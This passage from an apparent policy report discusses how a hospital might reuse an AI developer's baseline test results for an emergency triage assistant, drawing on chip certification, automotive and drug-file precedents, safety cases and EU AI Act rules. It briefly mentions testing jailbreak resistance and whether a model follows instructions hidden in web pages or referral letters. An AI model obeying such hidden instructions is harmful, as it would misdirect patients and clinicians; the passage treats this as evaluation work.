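A baseline regulator could also see which banks share a model. The federal guidance advises each bank to consider how its own models depend on common data or assumptions, but a bank can't see which models its competitors use. Several banks could each validate the same fraud detector properly without knowing that a flaw in it would expose them all. Banking regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI in October amid concern about financial stability, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026),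 in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

Schools would benefit from a baseline because they are the least able to test anything themselves. A developer can deal with resistance to jailbreaks, protection of personal data and notice of model changes once for all its products. The EU's code wouldn't cover the risks specific to schools, since the manipulation risk it requires developers to assess concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, not a 13-year-old who has stopped confiding in friends. A model that solves every homework problem immediately would also do very well on a general mathematics test, even if students learned little from using it.

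## Using the results of one layer in the next

A hospital, bank or school can't repeat every test that a model's developer has already run, and repeating most of them would be a waste. But a baseline result describes a model under particular test conditions, which may differ a lot from those in the product people use.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant, built on a general-purpose language model, for its emergency department. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the assistant asks follow-up questions. It suggests an urgency level to the triage nurse, who decides how soon each patient sees a doctor. It also drafts advice for waiting patients. A filter and then a clinician check each draft before the patient sees it. The model's developer has published a long report of baseline results, and the hospital's evaluator needs to know which of these results are usable.

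### Conditions for relying on a baseline result

The evaluator can reasonably rely on a good result if five conditions hold:

1. The product uses the same version of the model that the developer tested.
2. Its settings are the same as in the test, or stricter.
3. The assumptions behind the test are written down and hold in the product.
4. The report has enough detail for someone else to judge the test.
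5. Nothing has changed since the test that would invalidate the result.

The first condition is hard to check because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it without renaming it. So the hospital needs a contract that gives it a fixed version, or at least notice of changes.

Settings include the model's instructions, tools and filters. Whether a setting is "stricter" depends on the hazard. A filter that blocks all talk of overdoses makes the model harder to misuse, so an earlier good result on misuse still holds. But the same filter could stop the assistant from asking a patient how many painkillers they took, so an earlier good result on helpfulness no longer holds.

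The third condition fails if, for example, the developer tested short, clear questions in English but the hospital's patients type in a dozen languages while in pain.

Detailed results matter because an overall score can hide how little the developer tested in a particular area. Suppose the model answered 99% of 2,000 questions safely, but only 40 of them were about medical emergencies. Even if it answered all 40 safely, its failure rate on emergencies could plausibly be about 7%. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers publish a statement of which functions their evaluation covered and which interactions they haven't tested yet. The hospital could then see the gap immediately.

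The last condition also covers changes outside the product. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, last year's result on jailbreak resistance is out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

Bad results are easier to reuse than good ones. If the developer found that its model follows instructions hidden in documents, the hospital should assume that the assistant does too, until a test of the assistant shows otherwise.

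The evaluator can also check whether a good baseline result still holds in the finished assistant by rerunning a small random sample of the questions. Suppose the model failed 1% of the baseline questions, and the assistant fails five of the 100 in the sample. If the true failure rate were still 1%, five or more failures would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so something in the product has probably made the model worse.

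The FDA seems to be thinking along similar lines in its August discussion paper on generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that evaluators would assess the final device "and not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build products on.)

Other industries have reused safety and security evidence for years, and three of their methods are worth looking at closely.

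### A chip and its software

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, including bank cards. A bank card combines a chip with software, often from different companies, and the same type of chip may also go into health cards and passports. Composite evaluation lets a laboratory test the chip once and reuse the results for each product. Common Criteria's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2012) describes the process, which works roughly like this:

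1. A laboratory tests the chip against a document that sets out its security requirements, and a certification body certifies it.
2. The chip maker gives the software developer that document and a manual. The manual is essential because some of the chip's protections do nothing until the software configures or activates them.
3. The chip's laboratory writes a special report for the laboratory that will evaluate the finished card, including information about its attempts to attack the chip.
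4. The second laboratory checks that the software follows the manual, then tests and attacks the finished card.
5. A certification body certifies the whole card.

The second laboratory also has to confirm that the evaluated version of the software is running on the evaluated version of the chip, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024). Even if the chip and the software are already certified separately, someone has to evaluate the combination.

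The current rules are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024). The chip's assurance level should normally be at least as high as the card's, so that a card tested against expert attackers doesn't depend on a chip tested only against amateurs. The special report goes to the card's laboratory and certification body. Keeping it from the software developer protects the chip maker's secrets.

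The report can be reused for at most 18 months. In a chain of products, the oldest report sets the deadline. Suppose one laboratory reports on a chip in January 2025 and another reports on its operating system in January 2026. An evaluation of a payment application that runs on both must be ready by July 2026, although the second report is then only six months old. If a major new kind of attack appears earlier, the certification body can demand a reassessment of the chip. The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme also uses composite evaluation (see ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1*, 2024, last updated in December 2025).

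This analogy fails for a general-purpose model because the model has no complete manual. A chip has a limited set of commands, and its maker can specify how software should use each one. But a language model accepts any text, and one extra sentence in the hospital's instructions might change its answers to thousands of questions. The chip in a bank card also stays the same for years, while a developer can replace an online model overnight. The version check, the report on attacks and the expiry date would be useful for AI, but an 18-month expiry period would be far too long when developers release new models every few months.

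### A car part without a car

Makers of electronic parts for cars often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

Normally, a carmaker would give the supplier the safety goals, the system design and the operating conditions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about whatever is missing. It derives the part's safety requirements from these assumptions, then designs and validates the part accordingly.

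For example, the supplier of a braking chip might assume that the car will detect within 10 milliseconds that the chip has stopped responding. The supplier gives the carmaker a list of such "assumptions of use". The company that builds the chip into a system has to verify and fulfil all of them, according to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*.

If the car in fact takes 50 milliseconds, the mismatch leads to an impact analysis, according to Renesas, another chip maker. The carmaker might add a faster monitor, ask for a different chip, or show that 50 milliseconds is still safe for this car. Assumptions can also cover the part's intended use, or protections the part needs from the rest of the car, such as checks on messages between components.

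This is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because a list of assumptions is quick to write and helps the next evaluator decide what to check. The model's developer might state that it tested conversations of up to 20 messages, in English, with adults, and assumed that a qualified person would check any medical advice. The hospital's evaluator could go through the list and find that half the assumptions don't hold.

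But the supplier of a braking chip knows that it will be used to stop a vehicle. The developer of a general-purpose model has to write assumptions for shops, clinics and power grids, and will miss some. A missed assumption, such as that the user is calm, may be the dangerous one. Assumptions about people are also much harder to verify than reaction times. A nurse may check every suggestion from the model on a quiet morning and hardly any at 3 a.m. with 40 people waiting.

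### Secret ingredients

The maker of a drug's gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe, even though the FDA needs it to assess the drug. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) uses this example to explain drug master files. The steps are:

1. The capsule maker sends the FDA a confidential file. The FDA ordinarily neither approves nor rejects it, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw.
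2. The capsule maker signs a letter that authorises a particular drug company to refer to the file.
3. When that company applies for approval of a drug, the FDA reads the file as part of the application. The drug company doesn't need to see it.
4. If the capsule maker later changes the file, it has to notify every authorised company in writing.

*Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation by an FDA supervisor, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A file on an ingredient covers two factories, and nobody has ever inspected the second. The drug company buys only from the first, but its letter doesn't specify this, so the FDA assumes it uses both and doesn't approve the drug. The FDA approves it once an amended letter names only the first factory. A reference to a file about an AI model would similarly have to name the version and settings the product uses.

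In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether developers of foundation models could voluntarily submit files like these for use in reviews of medical devices. According to the law firm Hall Render's summary of the paper, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. Many device makers could refer to the same file, but it wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. The FDA hasn't decided on any of this, and says the paper doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

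The FDA can learn a lot about how a capsule will behave from its recipe, but it can't work out from a model's architecture and training data whether the triage assistant will recognise a heart attack. Test results and known failures would be more informative. Secrecy is also a bigger problem with a model. If the model often misjudges symptoms in children, the company that builds the assistant needs to know so it can design around the problem, but it can't learn this from a file that only the FDA can read. It would be better to keep trade secrets in the file and disclose known weaknesses to every company that builds a medical product on the model, as a chip maker gives software developers its manual.

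No law requires a drug master file either, but a capsule maker that refuses to provide information will lose customers. An AI developer that earns most of its money outside medicine has less reason to provide it.

### Sorting the results for the triage assistant

With the five conditions and these precedents in mind, the hospital's evaluator might sort the tests as follows.

| Test | What to do | Reason |
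|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Carry over | The assistant adds no tools or knowledge that an attacker could use |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Carry over | The assistant can't run code or browse the internet |
| Reciting personal data from training | Carry over | The training data are the same |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Repeat | The assistant reads referral letters, which could contain them |
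| Invented facts | Repeat | It now answers from the hospital's records |
| Misspellings and other languages | Repeat | The hospital's patients write differently from the test authors |
| Refusals | Repeat | A question about an overdose may come from someone who has taken one |
| Missed emergencies and false alarms | New | The baseline has no agreed urgency levels |
| Whether nurses catch mistakes | New | It depends on the staff, the screen and the workload |
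| Differences between groups of patients | New | Heart attacks, for example, can present differently in older people |
| What happens if the assistant stops working | New | The department must keep running |

The results that carry over are those the hospital would find hardest to reproduce. The hospital has no experts in biological weapons, and the danger they pose doesn't depend on its emergency department. If the hospital later lets the assistant run code, the second row changes to "repeat".

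When repeating a test, the evaluator can usually keep the developer's method and replace the material. For example, if the developer hid instructions in web pages to see whether the model would follow them, the hospital can hide the same instructions in referral letters.

The new tests need limits on both missed emergencies and false alarms. If they limited only missed emergencies, an assistant could pass by calling every patient urgent. Suppose 200 patients arrive each day, and 20 of them are emergencies. If the assistant misses 5% of the emergencies, it misses one a day. If it also gives false alarms for 20% of the other 180 patients, 36 people who could have waited join the 19 real emergencies at the front of the queue, and the real emergencies wait longer. The FDA's paper raises both problems, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative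 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a profile for triage could also require calibrated confidence. If the assistant gives each of 500 patients a 10% chance of having an emergency, about 50 should turn out to have one, and the match between predicted and actual rates should hold for men and women and for young and old patients.

The hospital could start with what the FDA calls "shadow deployment", in which the assistant assesses real patients but nobody acts on its suggestions. In 15 days it would assess about 300 emergencies, and if it missed none, the hospital could rule out a miss rate above about 1%. This wouldn't show what nurses do with the suggestions, so the hospital would still need a study in which nurses use them.

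### Joining the layers in a safety case

By now the hospital has evidence from the model's developer, the company that built the assistant, and its own staff. It needs to show how this evidence supports the conclusion that the assistant is safe enough to use, and a safety case can do this by linking each claim to the evidence for it. British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the railway and offshore oil industries adopted them later, after accidents of their own.

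Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means that the case weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy. Integrated means that it connects the technical evidence with the people and organisations around the system. Grounded means that it builds on established safety engineering, which starts from hazards. The case has up to four linked parts, which could apply to the triage assistant like this:

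- The ethical argument asks who benefits and who bears the risk. Shorter waits for most patients wouldn't justify longer ones for those who can't read well.
- The system argument covers the whole emergency department. It lists the hazards, such as a missed heart attack, and the safeguards against each.
- An argument about a purpose-specific model covers any AI trained for one task, such as a separate program that reads heart traces.
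- An argument about the general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and its guardrails. This is where most of the baseline results belong.

A reader should be able to trace any hazard to a test and any test to a hazard. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that looks for wildfires. The hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The system's safety requirements are therefore to identify 95% of active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. A fourth requirement limits false alarms to the rate of an existing service, an average of 52 a month.

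In another of their examples, starting from the hazard led to a change in the model. Researchers had trained an AI to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can be dangerous. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in only 3%. A general accuracy test might have missed this problem. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the safety case would need either a good reason to accept it or another safeguard.

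The main benefit for a layered regime is that if the model's developer withdraws a baseline result, the hospital can look up which claims depended on it and repeat only the tests for those claims.

### Objections to safety cases

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into mere paperwork, and cite the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible. The lack of evidence is a serious gap for a 60-year-old method, although a controlled trial would be hard to run because some facilities, such as nuclear plants, would have to operate without a safety case.

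People who write an argument for safety may also stop looking for evidence against it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses a version of this criticism by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This reply works for a team that starts early, but it does little to answer the criticism when a company hires a consultant to write the case a month before release.

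One proposed remedy is a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. Even so, the hospital could ask someone who did not help build the assistant to spend a week trying to refute its safety case.

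*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes two further criticisms of safety cases for advanced AI. The first is that developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. Aviation engineers base their confidence on careful decisions made throughout an aircraft's design, and tests are only part of the evidence. The second is that some proposals divide the case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, and so fail to account for how the parts affect one another.

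The second criticism applies to any layered regime, since the model's developer and the hospital will inevitably write different parts. The BIG argument addresses it by making the links between the parts explicit, but someone has to be responsible for those links. The hospital, or the company that sells it the assistant, is best placed to do this because the model's developer doesn't know about the emergency department.

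The BIG argument is also mostly untested as a whole. Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress, and call urgently for more case studies of real AI systems. They note that safety arguments for the most advanced models are still at an early stage and lack independent scrutiny. These arguments are therefore the weakest part of the structure, and they are also where the baseline results would go.

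### When safeguards fail together

The hospital's safety case might include a claim about dangerous advice, such as a message that tells a patient with chest pain to go home. In separate tests, the filter misses 5% of dangerous answers and clinicians miss 10%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of dangerous answers that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

That is 5 out of every 1,000. But suppose clinicians always miss half of the dangerous answers that pass the filter, and 10% of the rest. The share is then

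0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 2.75%

This is five and a half times as high, or between 27 and 28 out of every 1,000.

One reason to expect something like this is that the filter stops the crude mistakes, so the mistakes that reach the clinician are plausible. Another is that the filter and the clinician may lack the same fact. If a patient forgets to mention that they take blood thinners, advice to rest after a fall may look fine to both.

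The hospital can't tell from the two separate test results which figure is right. Clinicians who miss 10% of dangerous answers overall might miss about 7.6% of those the filter would have stopped and 55% of those it lets through. The evaluator therefore has to test the clinicians on the answers that got past the filter. Out of 1,000 dangerous answers, about 50 will get through. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the clinicians miss 5 of these, but not if they miss 27.

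Adding another safeguard may also help little if it tends to fail on the same cases as the existing ones. Suppose a second clinician also misses 10% of dangerous answers. If all the safeguards failed independently, the combined rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. But if the second clinician always misses the same half as the first, it falls only from 2.75% to about 2.5%.

Adding a safeguard that relies on different information would help more. A nurse who measures the patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level can notice an emergency that nobody could see in the text. Habli and colleagues include redundancy and diversity among the safeguards that a system argument should justify, and diversity matters more here. A second filter built on the same language model as the assistant would provide redundancy but very little diversity.

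Reusing evidence saves money, but it also makes the layers less independent. If the hospital's evaluator borrows the developer's test questions, or uses the same language model to grade the answers, the sector evaluation can miss the same problems as the baseline. This is another reason to rerun a sample of the baseline questions in the finished product and to write some new ones.

### What should reopen an evaluation

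Six months after the assistant goes into service, the model's developer releases a new version and announces that it will retire the old one. The new version may well be better on average, but the hospital's evidence is about the old one.

Suppose the hospital has kept 1,000 past emergencies as a test set. The old and new versions each miss 20, so both score 98%. But the new version catches 15 that the old one missed and misses 15 that the old one caught. If 12 of the 15 newly missed patients were over 80, the update has made the assistant more dangerous for old people without changing its score. The evaluator should therefore compare the versions case by case.

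It makes sense to decide in advance which changes require which tests. Bisconti and Galisai recommend a documented decision rule of this kind, because a full evaluation after every change would cost too much. For the triage assistant, it might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours on the nurse's screen | Nothing, but keep a record |
| New instructions to the model, or a new filter | The stored cases and the attacks |
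| New version of the model | The same, plus two weeks of shadow deployment and a check of which baseline results still apply |
| Use in a children's hospital | The sector evaluation, with new cases |
| The assistant sends patients home without a nurse | The whole sector evaluation, including a clinical study |
| A new kind of attack, or a rise in missed emergencies | Whatever the problem calls into question |

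The last row matters because an assistant can get worse without anyone changing it. In a flu epidemic, for example, it might handle so many patients with a fever that it misses one with meningitis. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a design changes, whereas the performance of generative AI can drift even when the design stays the same. The FDA's paper therefore suggests repeating benchmarks regularly and having clinicians review samples of real cases.

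The hospital also has to find out that a change has happened. The model's developer, rather than the device maker, may initiate it (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates and mentions contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A simple technical control would be to run 200 fixed questions every night and raise an alarm if the pattern of answers shifts.

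In the United States, a device maker can send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make to a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes later without a new submission. Covington reports that the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

The plans suit a change that the maker can describe precisely, such as retraining a scan reader every year on new images from the same type of scanner. They suit generative AI less well. Hall Render notes that updates to foundation models, prompts and retrieved documents can be hard to specify in advance. The company behind the triage assistant can't describe next year's model, because another company will build it.

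It could, however, describe the tests that next year's model has to pass, including one for new clusters of misses in any group of patients. It isn't clear whether the FDA would accept a plan that specifies the tests in detail but describes the change only loosely. The options in its paper range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before each change. For a tool that affects who sees a doctor first, a plan with strict tests seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the FDA can see the results.

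The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count. This exception is similar to the American plans.

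The EU's test works well in clear cases. New colours on a screen clearly don't require a new assessment, and an assistant that starts to send patients home by itself has a new purpose. A new version of the model is harder to judge, because the provider can't know whether the update affects compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirement, until it has tested the new version. A provider that wants to avoid a new assessment has an incentive not to test thoroughly. The rule would be more reliable if every change of model triggered a short set of fixed tests, and the results determined whether the provider needed a full assessment.

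## Keeping baseline and sector rules consistent

If the company behind the triage assistant wants to sell it in the EU as a medical device, it has to comply with both the AI Act, a horizontal law, and EU device law, a sectoral one. Different people wrote the two laws at different times, and each has its own tests, documents and definitions. Unlike a hospital deciding which test results to reuse, the company has no choice about which legal duties to meet.

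Four checks show whether a baseline and a set of sector rules fit together:

1. Every serious risk has a test in at least one layer.
2. A company can obey all the rules at once.
3. Nobody has to repeat a test unless the repeat produces new information.
4. The layers share their terms and their formats for evidence.

The American guidance on bank models has a gap of the kind the first check is meant to find. The guidance doesn't cover a language model that recommends loans, and the agencies haven't yet written tests to use instead. A footnote makes this gap visible, but a gap is harder to spot when two authorities each think the other has covered it. For example, the AI authority might treat missed emergencies among patients who write in a second language as a clinical matter, while the device inspectors treat them as a question of bias.

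*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI in the EU, gives an example of contradictory duties. A legal technology start-up said it was hard to reconcile the duty to keep logs with professional secrecy, which works differently in each country. Investigators may need a record of every question and answer to find out why a product failed, but a lawyer may not be allowed to let outsiders read a client's questions. Encrypted logs that only the law firm can open would help, although investigators would then depend on the firm they are investigating.

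Suppose the triage assistant handles 3,000 stored emergencies without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If a second authority asks for the same test and the company runs the same cases again, the bound does not change. If the company ran 3,000 new cases without a failure, the bound would fall to about 0.05%.

Mismatched terms can make good evidence useless. If 5% of patients are ill, a tool that labels every patient healthy is 95% accurate but detects none of the ill ones. A device inspector who wants to know what share of ill patients a tool detects can't work it out from a report that gives only "accuracy". Kilian and colleagues point out that "performance" would be a better name for the AI Act's accuracy requirement, because accuracy is only one measure of performance.

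The checks can conflict, because the quickest way to remove a repeated test is to drop one of the two, and the dropped test may have covered something the other didn't.

Lawmakers have four main ways to keep baseline and sector rules consistent. They can add sector profiles to general test methods, merge AI checks into a sector's existing procedures, remove a general duty where sector law has an equivalent one, or move a whole sector out of the general law. The EU now has some version of all four.

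### One method, different limits

The EU writes shared methods into harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Independent consultants check how each part of the standard corresponds to the law, and the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", which the Commission says means authorities must prove that a product doesn't comply.

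Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to provide "hooks" where a sector profile can insert its own limits. For example, a general standard for robustness could specify how to distort an input, how many times to run the test and what to report. A medical profile might then require a triage assistant to catch 95% of emergencies even when patients misspell their symptoms. A machinery profile might require a robot arm to stop for a hand 9,999 times out of 10,000, even with dust on its camera. A laboratory could use much the same methods and report format for both.

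This makes terms much more consistent and reduces repeated work, but it can leave gaps. If nobody writes the profile, a company could run the robustness test, find that its product fails 30% of the time, report this correctly and still comply with the standard. The presumption of conformity makes the gap worse, because an authority that notices the problem has to argue against a document the Commission has endorsed.

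A shared method also needs a rule for differences between laboratories, since AI systems can give different outputs to the same input. Suppose an assistant must catch at least 95.5% of emergencies, and two laboratories each test it on 1,000. If one finds that it catches 96% and the other 95%, it passes at the first laboratory and fails at the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property, not as identical outputs, and require confidence intervals for safety measurements.

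A profile written mainly by large manufacturers may require tests that only they can afford. Only a small fraction of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were active in AI standardisation, and several thought the process favoured large corporations.

### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. AI in products under either section can be high-risk, but the consequences depend on the section.

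Section A now has eleven entries, including the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products has to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. Section B covers products such as cars, trains and aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to these products directly. Its requirements apply only when the EU writes them into the sector's own law, so a driverless car in Europe mainly has to satisfy the vehicle rules.

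Companies with Section A products can merge much of the work. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets them build the Act's tests and documents into those that product law already requires. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management (a company's procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products). The triage company could therefore keep one list of hazards that includes both "misses a heart attack" and "follows instructions hidden in a referral letter".

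The amended Act also provides for a single assessment procedure. A company with a Section A product follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of it. The triage assistant could have faced a conflict, because emergency triage is also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, but the maker of a system that falls under both follows the product procedure.

Merging helps prevent repeated tests and puts the evidence in one place. It doesn't resolve contradictions, because both laws still apply in full. It can also create gaps in practice if the AI questions take up three pages of a 400-page device file and the assessor knows far more about infusion pumps than about language models. Bisconti and Galisai recommend an index that links each piece of evidence to a legal provision. An assessor could then at least see which provisions have no evidence.

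Late standards can undo some of the savings. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, a manufacturer that normally assesses its own products might have to pay an outside body to do it.

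### Switching off one duty at a time

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the AI Act, introduced an equivalence test for Section A products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The test works like this:

1. The Commission takes a specific duty from Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 of the AI Act. These cover matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy.
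2. It looks for a duty in a Section A law that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well.
3. It checks that limiting the AI Act's duty wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection.
4. It adopts a delegated act, which is a legal act that fills in the details of a law. The act has to specify the AI systems and duties concerned, the conditions and the extent of the limit.
5. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one blocks the act.

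The final text provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Parliament would have had no veto over the implementing acts described in some reports of the political deal in May.

For the triage assistant, the Commission might decide that device law already covers the risk of a missed heart attack well enough. It could then remove that part of the AI Act's risk management duty. But the duty also covers fundamental rights, and device law may barely cover an assistant that is medically safe for everyone but regularly makes disabled patients wait longer for no good reason. The Commission can limit a duty only "to the extent" that the two laws are equivalent, so the fundamental rights part should remain.

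Because the text refers to "health, safety *or* fundamental rights", a company could claim that equal protection of safety is enough. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the test, since the comparison is with the particular duty and overall protection mustn't fall. It would be safer for each delegated act to address health, safety and rights separately.

There is also no agreed way to measure equivalence. Comparing the wording of two laws is easy, but similar wording can lead to very different inspections. The Commission could plant known faults in a few test systems, send them through both procedures, and see which faults each one finds. If the device procedure missed biased systems that the other caught, the two wouldn't be equivalent, even if the laws were worded similarly.

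The EU already has a narrower rule of this kind for cybersecurity. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, which are in the same article, still apply. This is a sensible model because it removes one overlap without changing the other requirements.

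Compared with the other tools, the equivalence test offers a good balance between avoiding repeated tests and avoiding gaps. A duty stays in force until someone has made a case for limiting it. The main danger is that if the EU later weakens the sector law, the two duties may no longer be equivalent, yet the exemption could remain in force. Each delegated act should therefore lapse, or at least go back to the Commission for review, when the sector law changes.

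### Why machinery left

The same Regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Suppose a company makes a warehouse robot arm with a camera meant to stop the arm when a person comes near. Before the change, the company would have had to read the AI Act alongside the Machinery Regulation. Now the Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, and these are supposed to apply by 2 August 2028.

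So the robot maker still has to meet the AI requirements. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

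This is stricter than the arrangement for aircraft, which were already in Section B. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", rather than make sure the rules reflect them, and it has no comparable deadline.

Lawmakers explained the decision to move machinery only briefly, citing possible overlaps between the two laws, the "specific nature" of the sector and the need for simpler rules. Industry had also campaigned for the move. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital industries, says in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that the move was a key proposal in a joint letter signed by more than 50 associations.

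Moving a sector to its own law is the most thorough way to remove contradictions and repeated tests, because companies then have one set of rules to follow. It also makes people who know the machines responsible for the rules. But it has the greatest risk of leaving gaps, particularly in the protection of fundamental rights.

Suppose the robot's camera is confused by headscarves, so the arm stops whenever a woman wearing one walks past. If this happens 30 times a shift and each restart takes 40 seconds, she loses 20 minutes, misses her targets and perhaps her bonus. Nobody gets hurt, though, and a safety engineer would consider an unnecessary stop a fairly good kind of mistake. The AI Act's rules on data cover bias that leads to discrimination, but the requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation must be "health and safety requirements". The duty to keep protection consistent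 with the AI Act is a reason to cover the headscarf problem anyway, but we won't know whether the Commission has done so until it writes the requirements.

Separate laws can also come to define the same term differently. Suppose the eleven laws still in Section A followed machinery to Section B, and each sector defined "robustness" in its own way. A laboratory comparing results between any two of the twelve sectors might need 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 translations. With one common definition, it would need at most twelve, one for each sector. A change in the AI Act's requirements would also apply directly to Section A products, while each Section B sector would need its own amendment.

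### Why medical devices stayed, for now

DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal left medical technology behind because device makers, 95% of which are small or medium-sized, would still have overlapping duties under two laws. Kilian and colleagues found some support for this complaint. Even health care companies with experience of American and European approvals had trouble aligning the AI Act with device law. One company knew exactly how the rules applied to its imaging tools but was unsure what would happen when it added language processing.

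Lawmakers gave no reason in the final text for treating devices differently from machinery. A plausible reason is that they could settle the matter in a separate reform of device law, which the Commission had published on 16 December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. DIGITALEUROPE describes that proposal as a fix for the overlap. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, instead warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) of a "sector exit" from the AI Act in the shadow of the device reform.

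Both organisations have a financial interest, since DIGITALEUROPE's members pay for assessments and TÜV-Verband's members sell them. Either may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence about which AI faults device inspections catch, and neither statement includes any.

The reform is not yet law. Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so medical devices remain in Section A as of early December 2026.

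The reform could shrink the AI Act's reach even if medical devices remain covered by it. Trevino notes that the reform would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. If a reclassified device no longer needs a third-party assessment, its AI stops counting as high-risk through product law. The maker is then freed from the Act's extra duties, even though no one has checked whether device law protects patients equally well.

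If lawmakers did remove devices from the AI Act, they would also have to clarify whether the Act's list of high-risk uses still covers the triage assistant.

For medical devices, the equivalence test seems better than an exit. Device law is older and more demanding than the law in many other sectors, so the Commission may well find several duties it can lift. But it would have to justify lifting each one, and duties without an equivalent would still apply. The best argument for an exit is that device makers need an answer soon, and comparing duties one by one is slow.

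### What double compliance costs

DIGITALEUROPE said the change for machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. It cited the study by Kilian and colleagues as the basis for this figure.

The study's section on the cost of compliance reports much smaller amounts:

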